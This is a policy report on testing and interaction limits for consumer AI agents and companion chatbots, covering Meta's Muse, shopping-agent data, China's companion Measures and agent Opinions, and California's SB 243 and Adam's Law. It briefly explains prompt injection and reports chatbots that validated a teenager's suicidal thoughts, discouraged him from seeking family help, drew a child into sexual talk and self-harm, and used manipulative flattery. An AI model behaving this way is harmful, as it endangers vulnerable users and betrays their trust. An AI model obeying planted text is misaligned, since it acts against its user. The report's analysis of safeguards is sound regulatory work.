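# Testing Before Release and Enforceable Limits for Consumer AI Agents

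## What consumer AI agents do and what regulators can ask of them

A consumer AI agent is a program that deals with members of the public, or acts for them, and can take actions as well as answer questions. It can buy a television, book a flight, send an email or refund a customer. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses the actions, and ordinary software carries them out using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. These agents spread quickly in 2026, and most were released to the public without any outside body examining them first.

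Unlike a chatbot, which only answers, an agent can act for its user. A chatbot can help someone draft a reply to a colleague's email, but an agent can in theory receive the email, work out what its user might want to say and send the reply itself (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Muse, which Meta launched on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States, can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an AI safety research agenda with more than 100 contributors, also treats the ability to act as the one important difference between agents and earlier generative AI.

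A consumer AI agent works in a loop. The user states a goal, and the model proposes a step, such as opening a hotel's website. Software carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next step, until the job is done. A person may catch a chatbot's error before relying on it, but an agent may have already charged a card by the time anyone notices its mistake. The agent also reads web pages and messages written by strangers, who can plant text that it treats as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

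An agent may involve two companies, a developer that builds the model or the agent and an operator that offers it to the public. Meta is both for Muse, but a shop that rents a customer-service agent from a software firm is only an operator.

### Whom the agent works for

Some agents act for the consumer, as Muse does when it shops or books travel. Others act for a business, answering consumers' complaints, processing their refunds or recommending products to them. Companion chatbots are a third kind, though the word "agent" fits them least well because many of them only talk. Their makers build them to sustain a personal or emotional relationship with the user, so the risk lies more in the relationship than in any purchase.

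How many people let an agent shop for them depends heavily on what one counts. Southern (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*, reported that about half of US adults use chatbots that answer questions. Bisaha (2026), in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*, cited a National Retail Federation figure that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping over the Thanksgiving weekend, which could mean only asking for gift ideas. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reported that visits to US retail sites from AI services had risen 91% in a year, but these were visits by people who clicked a link and then mostly did their own buying.

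The narrower measure counts only orders that the agent itself places and pays for. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) tracks these across the merchants that use the company's fraud-prevention service. In the days around Black Friday, agents placed 197 times as many orders there as in the 2025 peak season, when they placed very few. Muse, then less than three months old, accounted for 53% of agent orders in the week to 29 November. *美国黑五消费* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, put agents' share at 0.4% of online transactions and 0.2% of their value. These shares are hard to reconcile with Forter's finding that the average agent order was worth $218, against $98 for a direct purchase, because larger orders should make agents' share of value higher than their share of transactions. The two shares probably rest on different sets of merchants, and they are best read as "well under one per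 cent".

People are more willing to use AI for shopping than to let it make the purchase. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trusted it to handle transactions. Gartner (2026), a research firm, surveyed 322 US consumers in January and found that no more than 11% were willing to let AI make the purchase decision, even for household supplies.

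Evidence on agents that work for businesses is thinner, and much of it comes from companies that sell them. According to Salesforce's *AI and agents account for $262 billion of 2025 holiday spend*, agents handled 142% more tasks for customers that season, such as changing a delivery address or starting a return, than in the two months before. Salesforce does not state the starting number, and the growth came in the busiest weeks of the year. A survey by the marketing-software firm Braze found that 19% of consumers use AI agents in their dealings with brands, Chain Store Age reported. Wahba cites an estimate by the consultancy Kearney that Amazon's shopping assistant supported $12 billion of additional sales in 2025. Walmart reported that users of its assistant, Sparky, spent 35% more per order than the average customer. Sparky may persuade people to spend more, or people planning a large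 order may be more likely to use it. A regulator would want to know which, because a shop's assistant can sound like a helpful friend even though it works for the shop.

Companionship is much more common than delegated shopping, at least among the young. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion. Those who had reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness led people to the AI, the AI affected their social lives, or something else explained both. Common Sense Media's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) draws on a representative US survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, in which 65% had used a chatbot or companion in their free time and 47% of teenagers did so at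 least weekly. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be 13, yet 36% of nine-year-olds had used one.

These surveys do not isolate products sold as companions. Gallup asked about a use of AI rather than a type of product, and Common Sense Media grouped chatbots with companions. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that most children said they turn to chatbots for help with homework and also when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious. A rule that covers only products marketed as companions would therefore miss a good deal of the companionship people seek from other chatbots.

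### Three questions about one hotel booking

Lawyers at the US firm Davis Wright Tremaine give an example in a commentary on the AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill on shopping agents. A user might tell an agent that holds a payment card to "book a good hotel in New York", without naming a price. The agent then chooses a hotel, books it and pays far more than the user expected.

A regulator faced with bookings like this one can ask three things, which public debate often runs together:

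1. Must someone test the product before the public can use it?
2. What may the product do once it is on the market?
3. Who pays when it causes harm?

Testing, spending caps and compensation are separate issues, and settling one does not settle the others. An agent can pass a demanding test and still go on sale without a spending cap, and a law can impose a cap on agents that nobody has tested. A court can order compensation under old rules of contract or negligence even if the legislature has done nothing about tests or caps.

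All three sometimes appear in one document. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, advises businesses to test an agent and correct it before deployment, to tell customers about the AI where that might affect their decisions, and to regard themselves as responsible for the agent's actions, just as they are for an employee's.

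### Who checks the product before release

A pre-release test is an assessment that must take place before a company offers a product to the public or changes it substantially. Testing before changes matters more for agents than for most goods, because a developer can replace the model inside an agent overnight when the agent is already in use.

Pre-release control comes in three grades, which differ in who judges the product. Under self-declaration, the maker assesses its own product against set requirements, declares that it conforms and keeps the evidence for inspectors. Nobody outside the company has to examine the product before it goes on sale, but the authorities can punish a false declaration. Under third-party assessment, an independent body tests or audits the product. This can happen before or after sale, so it is a pre-release control only if the law makes the assessment a condition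 of sale. Under licensing, nobody may sell or use the product without permission from a public authority. The authority's failure to respond does not count as approval, so the maker bears the burden of any delay. A British call to test chatbots like medicines or air fryers therefore refers to two quite different regimes, since medicines need a licence and air fryers need only self-declaration.

The CMA's advice on testing is less demanding than all three. It includes no fixed list of tests and doesn't require firms to sign a declaration. But a firm may break the law if it takes no appropriate steps to train its agent, or fails to check that its supplier has done so.

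### What the agent may do after release

An interaction limit is a rule on how an agent may deal with a person. These limits fall into five kinds, according to what they restrict.

Time limits govern how long or how often someone uses the product. For example, a companion chatbot may end the session after an hour. That is about how long Common Sense Media found children had spent with AI if they had used it the day before the survey.

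Spending limits cap each purchase or the monthly total. A parent might let an agent order groceries up to $100 a week. Wahba reports that OpenAI's Wallet, unveiled in November 2026, lets an agent pay by card within limits the customer sets. How often a cap blocks a purchase depends on its level. About one in ten agent orders on Forter's network exceeds $500, so a per-purchase cap of $500 would not affect most of them.

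A limit on permission requires the agent to ask the user before taking certain actions. For example, the agent may fill the basket, but the user must press "buy". Willingness to give up this control varies by age. In a February 2026 Ipsos survey of 1,500 US adults, cited by Practical Ecommerce, 27% of Generation Z (born 1997 to 2012) would let an agent choose and buy without approval, compared with 4% of people born between 1946 and 1980. Many people seem to want something in between. In an Accenture survey reported by Chain Store Age, 32% would let an agent make the final choice within limits such as price but would make the payment themselves, while 9% would let it shop entirely on its own.

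Limits on pressure forbid certain ways of influencing the user's feelings or judgement. For example, a companion may not plead with someone who says goodnight, and a sales agent may not invent a deadline for a discount. Existing law already covers part of this. The CMA reminds firms that their offers must be genuine and that they must not make it hard for customers to exercise their rights.

Finally, rules on disclosure and exit ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI agent and can opt out. A refund chat meets both requirements if it opens with a notice that it is automated and has a button for reaching a member of staff.

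Any of these can be written into the agent's instructions or enforced by a barrier outside it. An agent instructed to spend no more than $300 may misread a price, forget a tax or be misled by a planted message. If the card issuer declines every charge above $300, those errors cannot produce a larger charge. This is a hard limit, because software outside the model enforces it and the model cannot exceed it by misjudgement. Some safeguards are difficult to classify. Muse waits for authorisation before it carries out a plan, and Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, describes a separate agent, Sentinel, that helps to keep it from doing things online that the user has not approved. A second agent is a useful check, but if it also relies on a model's judgement, it can misjudge too and is not strictly a hard limit.

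Hard limits suit money, permissions and time. A program can block a payment, for example, because it is a discrete event. No simple program can tell a warm goodbye from a manipulative one, so regulators concerned about pressure on users will have to rely more on testing and complaints. Forter found that 80% of agent orders in Black Friday week went through shops' ordinary web pages, which agents use much as human shoppers do. A shop may not know that its customer is a machine, so the operator or card issuer is usually better placed to enforce a spending cap.

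### Who answers for the loss

The CMA says a business is responsible for an AI agent that acts for it, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A breach of consumer law can cost the business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and it may also have to compensate customers. When an agent acts for a consumer, no single party is obviously responsible. The user gave the instruction, the developer built the model, the operator sold the service, and the seller, such as a hotel, took the money in good faith. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine point out that the AI AGENT Act would not allocate losses among these parties. Companion chatbots may harm someone's health, which a refund cannot repair, and this strengthens the case for acting before release.

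### Consumer testing and frontier testing

Governments already test some AI, but mostly to find out whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the government's conduct since then amounts to licensing in practice. The Secure AI Development Act, a companion to the AI AGENT Act, would require secure testing of advanced models.

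Bengio and colleagues list research priorities for consumer protection separately from those for biological and chemical risks and loss of control. For biological and chemical risks, they want thresholds for unacceptable risk and "uplift studies", which measure how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could do without it. For loss of control, they want tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. For consumer protection, they want to measure sycophancy, the tendency of a model to affirm a user's harmful beliefs, and to run real-world trials of effects on mental health with a gradual rollout, as in clinical trials. For agents in the economy, they want benchmarks that better predict reliability in real use and defences against prompt injection.

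A consumer test also has to examine the whole product, including the tools, the default settings and the confirmation screen, whereas a frontier test examines a model. It has to count how often ordinary things go wrong, while in a frontier test a single success at something catastrophic is enough to cause alarm. Wahba describes a consumer test of roughly this sort that Visa ran in autumn 2026. Visa sent 22 personal agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase that met the shopper's needs or in a suitable suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or did not know what to ask, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. A model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still fail in these ways. However, Visa has a commercial interest in agents that pay by card, and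 three products are a narrow sample.

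## China's rules for companion chatbots and AI agents

China already requires companies to assess companion chatbots when they bring them to market, under the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued the Measures with four other central departments. Jiang (2026), in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, reported that they were released on 10 April with a start date of 15 July. On 8 May, the CAC and two of those departments issued Implementation Opinions on intelligent agents, which deal with AI that carries out tasks. An agent that books hotels falls under the Opinions, a statement of policy, rather than the Measures, which are binding and carry penalties.

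According to Beijing News, the CAC lists harm to children first among its reasons for the Measures. Song and Wen (2026), in *AI拟人化新规正式落地*, describe a 2025 case in which a Chinese chat app drew a ten-year-old girl into sexual conversation and into cutting her wrist, although she had given her age. Zhong (2026), in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*, cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 schoolchildren in seven provinces and cities, in which over 60% had used AI and nearly half turned to it when something troubled them.

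### Which services fall under the Measures

Article 2 applies to a service if it is open to the public in China, imitates a natural person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication, and provides continuous emotional interaction. This interaction includes care, companionship and support through text, images, audio or video. The article excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research only if they involve no continuous emotional interaction, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text. The exclusion therefore depends on how the product behaves. A shop's refund bot is outside the Measures, but it could come under them if it began to chat with a lonely customer every evening.

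The CAC's draft of 27 December 2025 was broader. It covered any product that imitated human traits and engaged people in "emotional interaction", with no exclusions. In *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026), Mayer Brown interpreted the draft as covering personalised virtual assistants and interactive chatbots as well as companions. Lawyers at Han Kun, a Chinese firm, thought the meaning of "emotional interaction" might need clarification. The final version added the word "continuous" and the list of excluded services, which excludes most task-based agents.

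The definition still leaves much to judgement. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University whom Song and Wen interviewed, says that people disagree about what "emotional" means and that companies may prefer to close a service rather than guess. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law told Southern Metropolis Daily that "continuous" is the key word. Zhang thinks a tool that quietly acquires an emotional memory and gradually becomes a companion would break the rules. The Measures can therefore apply to a general chatbot not sold as a companion, but they set no number of conversations or days after which interaction counts as continuous.

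It is also unclear whether the Measures cover foreign services. Han Kun's lawyers thought the draft could cover services offered from abroad to people in China. Latham & Watkins, in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), considers this unlikely under the final text because the Measures, unlike China's 2023 regulation on generative AI, do not mention foreign providers.

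### The safety assessment and the app stores

The duty to assess falls on the operator. Under Article 22 it must carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the CAC's office in its province when:

1. it launches the service, or adds human-like interaction to an existing product;
2. new technology changes the service substantially;
3. the service has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
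4. the service poses a risk that could affect national security or the public interest;
5. the regulators specify some further occasion.

A provincial or national CAC office can also order an assessment by giving notice.

A companion app needs an assessment at launch even if it has only 500 users. Reaching a user threshold triggers another assessment, since many people are then exposed. The thresholds also cover large services that were already running when the Measures took effect. A threshold of 100,000 monthly users is low for a national platform. Tian Feng, a technology commentator quoted by Southern Metropolis Daily, notes that general assistants such as Doubao and Qwen easily exceed it.

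Article 23 requires the operator to report its safety measures, its handling of training data, and how it recognises and responds to users in extreme distress. It must give the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. It must also report on its protections for minors and older people, its handling of complaints, and its correction of any serious risks that it or the regulators have found. A service has little or no data on users or complaints at launch, so a first assessment has to rely on internal trials and forecasts. The assessment at 100,000 monthly users should be much more informative.

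The Measures set no pass mark. For example, an operator must explain how it detects suicidal users, but no article limits how many it may miss. Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told Xinhua that supporting standards still had to follow. Yao Rong, an education professor whom Zhong quotes, argues that pop-ups and a minor mode do not by themselves show that a platform has done its duty. Yao would also look at whether the product's design leads users to stay longer or become more dependent. A regulator could test this by running long simulated conversations, but Article 23 does not require such a test.

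The assessment is closest to self-declaration, since the Measures do not make the company wait for an official to approve its report. Article 27 requires the provincial CAC office to review the reports on paper every year and verify the situation. If a company has not carried out its assessment properly, the office must order it to redo the assessment by a deadline, and it may inspect the company's premises. Read strictly, these provisions would let a weak assessment stand for months before an official examined it. Dong and Wang, two legal scholars writing in the social science journal of Sun Yat-sen University, want an upfront risk evaluation and separate duties for direct and indirect providers. Separate duties would help where one company builds the model and another offers the companion.

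Before an app is released, Article 25 requires app stores to check the status of its safety assessment and official filings. These include the algorithm filing, in which a company registers details of its algorithm with the CAC. If the app breaks the rules, the stores must refuse to list it, attach a warning, suspend it or remove it. This saves the state resources, because a few stores control access to most phones and have much more to lose than a small developer. It also gives the paperwork a practical effect from the first day, even though the provincial office may not have reviewed it yet.

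However, the app stores check only that an assessment exists, not whether it is any good. They also check whole apps, while a single app may hold thousands of characters built by its users. Products sold outside the stores may escape the check altogether. For example, the robot maker UBTech announced a line of humanoid companions in June 2026, and a buyer who orders one directly would not need to use an app store.

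### Reminders, exit and emotional pressure

Operators must tell all users that they are dealing with an AI. Article 18 adds a reminder after two hours, but published accounts disagree about who receives it. Latham & Watkins lists it among the steps for users who show signs of excessive dependence, which would leave out most adults.

The wording of the article does not support this. One sentence says that when an operator notices signs of dependence, it must use a pop-up or something equally prominent to remind the user that the content comes from an AI. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) describes this duty without mentioning two hours. A separate sentence requires the operator to remind the user to watch the time each time continuous use of the service passes two hours (连续使用服务每超过2小时 in the Chinese that Zhong gives). City-Yuwa's translation of the whole article also keeps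 the two sentences apart. The two-hour reminder therefore applies to every user, dependent or not.

The reminder is still a mild restriction. An adult can dismiss it and continue for another two hours, and the Measures do not cap an adult's total time. They do not define continuous use either, so operators must decide whether a ten-minute break restarts the two-hour count. California's law on companion chatbots also relies on timed reminders.

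Article 19 sets a firmer rule on leaving. The operator must provide an easy way to exit and must stop the service promptly when the user asks, whether by closing a window, speaking a command or typing a keyword. It may not hold the user back by continuing the conversation. A company can build much of this as a hard limit, since ordinary software can recognise a button press or a fixed keyword and end the session before the model replies. A message such as "I should really go to bed" is harder to handle, because the system has to judge whether the user is asking to leave.

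Article 8 bans excessive flattery that induces dependence or addiction and damages the user's real relationships, as well as emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Under Article 10, operators may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. These provisions cover commercial manipulation, such as a virtual girlfriend who sulks until the user buys a gift. They are also the hardest to apply. Zhang told Southern Metropolis Daily that there are no quantified standards for deciding when an AI is inducing addiction, and Xue observes that private, one-to-one conversations are difficult to supervise.

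### Minors and people in crisis

Operators may not offer minors virtual partners, virtual relatives or any other virtual intimate relationships. Children under 14 need a parent or guardian's consent to use other human-like services. Article 14 also requires a mode for minors with options for time limits and regular reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending.

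The Measures give no figures for time or money, unlike China's rules on minors' online gaming, which fix the permitted hours, so companies have had to choose their own. Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规落地* (2026) describes reporters' tests of several companion apps as the rules took effect. Zhumengdao allowed minors 40 minutes a day, told them to rest every 15 minutes, and capped top-ups at RMB 50 each and RMB 200 a month. Xingye blocked minors from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. The caps and the night-time block can be hard limits.

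The protections for minors work only if the operator knows that the user is a child. EVE and MoMood required identity checks immediately, but the reporters could open new accounts on Zhumengdao, Xingye and Maoxiang and start chatting without an identity check. When a reporter told a Maoxiang character "I am 13", the app showed a warning that the reporter could close before continuing the chat. Article 14 requires operators to switch an identified minor to minor mode, so a warning that a child can dismiss looks inadequate if the company has good reason to believe the statement. Children who face an identity check can borrow a parent's phone number and identity card. Accounts registered as a minor's were hard to change back, and some young users found that characters they had talked to for a long time had disappeared.

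The crisis provisions also protect adults. Operators must collect the user's age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact at registration. If a user shows extreme emotion, the service must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If users clearly show that they intend to kill or harm themselves, or if they face or have suffered a major financial loss, the operator must step in to help and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact.

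This duty goes well beyond displaying a helpline number. A call to a relative could save a life, but it could also expose something the user told a chatbot precisely because the family did not know it. Some people may confide less once they know that a call is possible. The Measures make the duty subject to privacy but give no guidance on how to weigh the two. Zhang also lists the point at which a human should intervene among the thresholds that lack a quantified standard. Operators will alarm families needlessly if they set this threshold too low and miss people in danger if they set it too high.

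### Penalties and enforcement

Under Article 30, the authorities first apply the penalties in existing laws, such as those on data security and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, the authorities can warn or publicly criticise the operator, order it to correct the problem by a deadline, and make it suspend new registrations or related services. If the operator refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and add a fine of RMB 10,000 to 100,000. The fine is RMB 100,000 to 200,000 if the violation endangers life or health and causes actual harm.

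The largest fine is 200,000 yuan, or about US$30,000. UBTech's companion robots sell for RMB 119,800 to RMB 990,000, so the fine is roughly a fifth of the price of the most expensive one. A large platform could treat that as a minor expense, but a shutdown would be more serious because the service would lose its revenue and its users would go elsewhere. The Measures therefore get their force from the power to suspend services and remove them from app stores. They contain no scheme for compensating users, who have to rely on other law.

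Officials and companies began to act before the Measures took effect. In late April and early May, reporters from Southern Metropolis Daily tested several companion apps and found sexualised characters and a teenage mode that users could skip with one tap. On 28 May, Hangzhou's internet regulator told the newspaper that it had pressed one of the apps, EchoMe, to leave the app stores and fix its faults. EchoMe was still missing from them on 21 July. MoMood suspended its whole service on 21 May to bring it into compliance. According to Tian, a Shanghai campaign removed 14,000 rule-breaking agents, which shows how much material a regulator may face but not how many of the agents had harmed anyone.

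The largest change came from the companies. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its agent feature on 30 June, and Doubao and Qwen announced that theirs would end on 15 July. The Chinese word for agent, 智能体, covers both programs that perform tasks and personas that users create to talk to. In Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University connects the closures with long-term memory and role-setting, the features that can make a persona feel like a person. Doubao cited only a product adjustment in its notice. Xue attributes the withdrawals to compliance costs and uncertain risk, while Zhang thinks the platforms had too many user-built agents to check one by one. If they are right, the companies removed more than the legislators had banned because the definition was vague.

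The loss distressed some users. China Newsweek describes Yang Shuming, whose boyfriend died in a car accident in late June. She built an agent with his voice and their shared memories, and received the closure notice four days after finishing it. She said it felt like losing him again. It is unclear whether the agent would have helped her grieve or kept her from grieving, but a regulator that can close a companion service overnight should plan for users in her position. Article 20 requires only that operators give notice before they end a service.

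Compliance after 15 July was uneven. Peng (2026), in *AI伴侣乱象调查续*, found that another app from the newspaper's spring tests had added identity checks but still carried sexually suggestive characters. Peng also reports a four-month national campaign to protect minors online. Its first phase targets such characters, and its second examines how users enter and leave minor mode. In September the CAC's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) announced the second phase of a wider campaign against AI misuse, with violations of minors' rights among its targets. These reports describe takedowns, corrections and campaigns but no fines under the Measures, so it is hard to separate the effect of the Measures from that of press exposure and of powers the CAC already had.

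### The Opinions on intelligent agents

For agents that act, the relevant document is the Implementation Opinions of 8 May. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* provides an English translation. Item 6 calls for clear boundaries between three classes of decision:

- decisions that only the user may make;
- decisions that the agent may make once the user has authorised it;
- decisions that the agent may make autonomously.

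An agent told to book a good hotel in New York might compare hotels autonomously and need authorisation to pay, while the choice of a non-refundable rate might stay with the user. This allocation is only an illustration, since the Opinions do not assign particular decisions to each class. They require an agent to stay within the user's authorisation, and the user to keep the right to know about autonomous actions and the final say over them. The user can still cancel a refundable booking, but the final say is of little use after an irreversible step such as sending an email. Reversibility would therefore be a sensible basis for sorting decisions in the detailed rules.

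Item 11 divides agents by the field they work in. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the relevant sector regulators are to decide which uses are permissible and apply filing, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk fields, such as daily entertainment and office work, the Opinions favour self-assessment, information reporting, platform supervision and industry self-regulation. A shopping agent doesn't fit neatly into either group, because buying groceries is an everyday task but the agent handles money. Geopolitechs expects requirements to grow stricter the closer an agent comes to finance. The authorities could reasonably treat making the shopping list as low-risk and making the payment as sensitive.

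Item 7 promotes embedded rules and behavioural guardrails, and verifiable records of what agents do in important settings. A shopping agent could implement these as hard limits and an audit log. Item 12 encourages third-party testing of function, performance, quality and compliance, partly to help users choose between agents, but does not require agents to be tested before they are sold. Item 14 proposes voluntary credit ratings for companies, with consequences for those that induce purchases or conceal defects.

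The Opinions are a policy document rather than enforceable law, although some commentators describe them as law. Chinese departments normally issue binding rules by numbered order under names such as "measures" or "provisions", as they did with the companion rules (Order No. 21). The Opinions carry out a State Council policy on the spread of AI. Their governance items set no fines and use many verbs such as "explore", "encourage" and "improve". Even for sensitive sectors, filing, testing and recall are to follow existing laws, regulations and standards. Geopolitechs calls the document a policy framework, although its commentary sometimes presents the requirements as settled. The Opinions indicate what Chinese regulators may demand later, but a company cannot be fined for breaching item 6 as it can for ignoring Article 18.

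A Chinese shopping agent that offers no continuous emotional interaction therefore needs no safety assessment under the Measures, and the Opinions do not require one either. It must still comply with more general rules, including the 2023 regulation on generative AI, which covers services that produce content for the public.

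## California's laws on chatbots used by children

California's rules on companion chatbots mostly protect children. They go further than China's on outside checks because, from 2029, large operators will need an independent audit before they release certain products. The rules come from two statutes. SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires disclosures, break reminders and a protocol for users who talk about suicide. SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, adds a risk assessment before release and default limits on children's use. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

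### From SB 243 to Adam's Law

Newsom signed the first statute, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), on 13 October 2025. An operator must tell users that a companion chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. The operator must also publish a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and refer users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always tell them that the chatbot is an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis by legislative staff.

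SB 243 does not require operators to test a chatbot before release. An operator must have a suicide protocol before anyone may use the chatbot, but does not have to show that the protocol works. The duties to minors also depend on whether the operator knows that a user is a minor, so a company that never asks its users' ages has fewer duties than one that does.

A stricter bill, AB 1064, passed the legislature in the same session. It would have barred children from any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, or putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records an industry coalition's objections. Weight-loss tips may help most people but encourage disordered eating in others, and the chatbot cannot know who has an eating disorder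 unless the user mentions it. Testing could not prove compliance either. Developers can show that a model rarely encourages self-harm, but they cannot show that it never will, because a language model can produce almost any text.

Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025. He wrote that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on chatbots for minors, and that teenagers will grow up with AI and need to learn to use it safely. He promised to work on a new bill building on SB 243.

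OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, replaced their competing ballot measures with a joint one, as described in KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media announced in January 2026 that the joint measure would require age checks and parental controls and prohibit advertising aimed at children. Other child-safety groups objected to its content and to OpenAI's part in writing rules for itself. One group, Children Now, found "numerous loopholes" in it. The sponsors halted the campaign but do not seem to have formally closed it. An analysis of a parallel bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the effort as paused, with the ballot committee still open.

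Senator Stephen Padilla's SB 1119 adopted much of the measure's framework. The bill is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. According to his family's lawsuit, ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts for months and discouraged him from seeking his family's help.

Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. Successive versions on the news site CalMatters (2026) show that they removed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk to minors, punitive damages for families, and automatic delivery of full audit reports to the state's Attorney General. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids AI Chatbot Safety*, citing Politico, reported that amendments made days before the final vote narrowed families' right to sue. It is unclear whether OpenAI had any part in those amendments. The company supported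 the final bill, but O'Leary, its vice president for global policy, wrote to Newsom that implementation would offer chances "to improve key provisions".

### Who is covered and how operators establish age

The enacted text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. China's Measures apply to services that provide continuous emotional interaction, while California's definition depends on what a system is capable of. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, therefore expect the statute to cover some general-purpose chatbots. The law exempts customer-service bots, certain video-game characters and stand-alone voice assistants, so most agents that handle refunds or bookings for a business fall outside it.

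An operator can comply with the age rule either by determining each user's age or by giving every user the protections meant for children. If it determines ages and excludes minors, it has to do little more than publish a description of its age checks.

For apps, the age check relies on another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act. The operating system collects the user's age at account setup and sends apps one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. Websites may not receive this signal, in which case their operators must reasonably determine that the user is not a minor, the standard in California's 2024 social media law. Eichen and Leong report that draft regulations under that law accept facial age estimation, government identification and cryptographic proofs of age, but not a user's own statement.

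The signal is accurate only if the age entered on the device is correct. A 12-year-old using a parent's old phone could still appear to be an adult, much as Chinese children can pass an identity check with a parent's card.

### Limits on time, memory and emotional pressure

SB 1119 sets four defaults for children, which only a parent can change:

- the chatbot does not use earlier conversations in later ones;
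- push notifications are off;
- a continuous session lasts no more than one hour;
- total time with the operator's companion chatbots is no more than two hours a day.

If no parent has linked an account to the child's, the defaults stay in place. Parents can also block access altogether for a child under 16. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the operator may turn memory on by default if it has effective guardrails, such as controls that stop the chatbot from returning to high-risk topics.

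Ordinary software can enforce all four defaults, so they can be hard limits. The time limits are much firmer than the reminders under SB 243, whose effect on behaviour has to be tested in experiments. The statute does not define a continuous session, but the daily cap prevents a child from chatting all evening by taking a short break each hour. The cap applies to each operator separately, so a teenager could spend two hours on one company's chatbot and then open another's.

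The rules on conversation are less exact and require operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent the chatbot from, among other things, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, flattering the child excessively, or asking for purchases as a condition of the relationship. Operators may not sell children's data or use what a child reveals in conversation to target advertising, but they may show labelled advertisements related to an interest the child has expressed in that session.

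If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that operators must alert parents, but the statute lets them choose the crisis line instead when responding to such a threat, which matters for a child who is afraid of a parent. If the operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Those records amount to a limited audit log, and a family would need them to bring a case.

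### The risk assessment before release

From 1 July 2027, an operator that allows child users must complete a risk assessment before it offers a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. A modification is substantial if it materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it performs. Replacing the underlying model would normally count.

The assessment must cover four kinds of harm to children:

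1. reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm;
2. severe psychological or emotional harm that is reasonably foreseeable in a reasonable child;
3. highly offensive intrusions on legally protected privacy;
4. unlawful discrimination.

The operator must summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each harm and describe its methods, including the public benchmarks and research it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify running no other tests. This requirement is sensible because developers can tune a model to a known benchmark without making it safer in a long conversation. The operator must then take and document reasonable measures against the risks it has found.

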